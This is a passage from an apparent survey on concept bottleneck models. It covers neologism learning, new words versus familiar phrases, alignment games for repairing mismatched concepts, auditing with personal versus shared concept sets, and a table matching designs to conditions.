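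Hewitt and colleagues also disagree with researchers who want a complete map of a network's mechanisms, or as little abstraction as possible. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that the map was not enough to understand the system. This is an argument for working with concepts, but those concepts could still have familiar names.

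### Whether a new word escapes the old variation

A word can affect a model in ways people wouldn't expect from its meaning. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked the model for synonyms. The model's answers included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people don't use it to mean brevity.

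They also had the model describe seven new words in ordinary English, then replaced each word with its description. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83%. This gives some support to the view that existing language is sufficient, at least for simple instructions to a model. There were exceptions, such as a word that made the model say "like" more often. That word closed 103% of the gap, but its description closed only 32%.

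A description can work on a model and still mislead people. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model's description was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", and it also mentioned truncated sentences. A person reading this would expect garbled text, but the examples were wrong answers. The same could happen with automatically named concepts in a CBM, so testing a name on a second model doesn't replace testing it on users.

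People must also learn what a new word covers from a definition, from examples or from each other. Suppose a builder invents the word "trellic" for long beaks and teaches it with ten photographs. Some users may conclude that the beak has to be long for the head, and others that it has to be long for the body. If the two standards differ on 5% of photographs, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen ones will all fit both standards. The users would then have learned different concepts without knowing it. Including photographs on which the standards differ would prevent this, but it would also work with the existing phrase "long beak".

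Technical terms suggest that new words reduce variation but don't eliminate it. The Kellgren-Lawrence grade has no everyday meaning, but the knee radiologists still disagreed about some x-rays. Using the term consistently depends on training and adjudication as well as on the name.

A new word has one advantage over a familiar phrase. Users who have never seen "trellic" must look it up, whereas they may assume they already know what "long beak" means. To find out whether this outweighs the effort of learning the word, a builder could teach one group the new word and another the familiar phrase, with the same definition and examples, and then compare their labels on borderline photographs immediately and a month later. The two papers on new words tested only models. Until someone runs such a test on people, a builder has little reason to prefer new words to clear phrases for ordinary visual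 concepts.

### Repairing a mismatch during use

The designs described so far fix what each concept means before the model is used. Subramonyam and colleagues instead propose having people and systems find and repair mismatches as they work, through structured exchanges called alignment games. Their example of a mismatch is the children's poster.

A person's understanding of a concept in a particular task can be described as a frame, which includes the attributes that seem relevant, their values, the relations and limits among them, and their importance. Two people may both consider text size relevant but want different sizes, or agree on the size but disagree about how much it matters. How to fix the mismatch depends on which part of the frame differs.

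A game starts when someone notices evidence of a mismatch. One side then makes a move, such as giving an example, asking about an attribute or changing its weight. The other side accepts, rejects or modifies the move, and both check whether the result has improved. The game can end once any remaining differences don't affect the task.

In a bird model, the exchange might begin when a user changes "long beak" from yes to no for the third time. The system could explain that its labellers compared the beak with the head, and show a photograph where comparing it with the body gives a different answer. If the user says she compares the beak with the body, the system could teach her the labellers' standard or adjust the concept for her, then check on new photographs whether this worked. If both standards lead to the same species, it could leave the difference unresolved.

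The game doesn't determine whether the user or the system should change. The concept set remains shared if the user learns the labellers' standard. If the system adopts her standard instead, she has a personal concept from then on, which the builder has to handle like any other. The game deals with disagreement directly and may also reveal a missing concept, but adding that concept still requires new labels and training.

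The evidence so far is conceptual. Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework from the literature and more than 200 hours of discussion, then used it to reinterpret problems reported with three existing systems. One was a quiz generator that had trouble identifying what to focus on in a textbook passage. They suggest that the system could show which attributes it uses as signs of importance and let the teacher remove some and reweight others.

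They didn't run a user study of these exchanges. They say their examples don't show that the proposed repairs are the best ones, or even that mismatched concepts caused the original problems. They also warn that the frame a system displays may not match how it works internally. A CBM has a partial advantage here, because its concept scores and weights are used to calculate the answer. But its scores may still depend on the wrong evidence, and then discussing the word's meaning wouldn't fix the problem.

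A builder could test the idea by comparing an interface that offers these exchanges with one that has ordinary correction controls. The useful measures would be whether users' later corrections improve the answers, how long each repair takes, and whether it lasts until the next session. Builders would also have to decide what to store, since a record of someone's concepts can reveal their goals and priorities.

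### What personal concept sets give up

Shared concepts make it possible to audit a model across users. Suppose a hospital records "joint space narrowing" in 30% of one radiologist's patients and 20% of another's. With a shared concept, the difference suggests that the patients differ or that someone is making mistakes. If each radiologist has a personal cutoff, the cutoffs alone could explain the difference, and an auditor couldn't tell from the concept scores whether they do.

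When people differ only in where they set the cutoff for a concept, a shared measurement can preserve much of what the auditor needs. The model could estimate the width of the joint space in millimetres, then apply each radiologist's cutoff to decide whether to display "narrowed". The auditor would compare the measurements and keep a record of the cutoffs. This doesn't help with a concept such as "welcoming", where people may disagree about what to measure.

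Personal concepts also make it harder to compare users' judgments. Two people can't resolve a dispute about whether a street is welcoming by looking at their own models, because each model may confirm its owner's view. With shared concepts, they can at least tell whether they disagree about the street or about what "welcoming" means. A model that offers personal concepts should therefore be able to show the default version beside the personal one.

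People may also choose concepts that favour the answer they want. With 28 concepts available, there are 376,740 possible sets of six. A manager who dislikes a model's assessment of a job candidate could keep changing the set until the assessment improves. If each new set had an independent 10% chance of reversing the answer, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 sets reversed it. Real sets overlap, so their answers aren't independent and the chance is probably lower.

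The experiment with selective models didn't test this kind of motive, because the participants had nothing to gain from a particular answer. It did show that people choose less informative sets even without one. For decisions about other people, users should have to choose their concepts before they see the cases. The system should log every change and report how often the personal set and the default set give different answers. For a private photo collection, these precautions would be excessive, since a flattering choice affects nobody else.

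### Matching the design to the conditions

One concept set fits everyone if users match its labels about as often as they repeat their own answers weeks later, after allowing for careless mistakes. If users are consistent but don't match the labels, the builder needs to know whether they differ as individuals or as groups. In the table, "high stakes" means a wrong answer could seriously harm someone or affect their rights.

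| Audience | Domain | Stakes | Measured agreement | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained professionals | Settled terms | High | Users match the labels about as well as they repeat themselves | One fixed set |
| Trained professionals | Settled terms | High | Users are consistent but differ from the labels | One set, with labels checked against the professional standard, then definitions, examples and training |
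| Occasional public users | Visible properties | Low | Users differ in where they draw the line | One set, with measurable definitions in the names |
| Regular users | Visible properties | Low | Each user has a stable cutoff | A shared measurement with personal cutoffs |
| A few identifiable groups | No common authority | Low | High agreement within groups, low between them | Separate labels for each group, with a common default for comparison |
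| People affected by decisions about them | Contested terms, such as "fair" | High | Stable disagreement | One public set that replaces the contested terms with specific properties, and no personal selection |
| Individuals working on their own projects | Taste or style | Low | Stable personal differences | Personal concepts, with repair during use as an experiment |
| Any users | Known terms, but too many for the task | Any | High agreement on the names | Selection of a short list, with a fixed default if stakes are high |
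| Specialists | No established list, or important gaps | Any | Not yet known | Candidate concepts from a large pool or the model's own features, then tests of the names with users before deployment |
| Any users | Any | Any | Users often contradict their own earlier answers | A clearer question or better input first, and removal of the concept if that fails |
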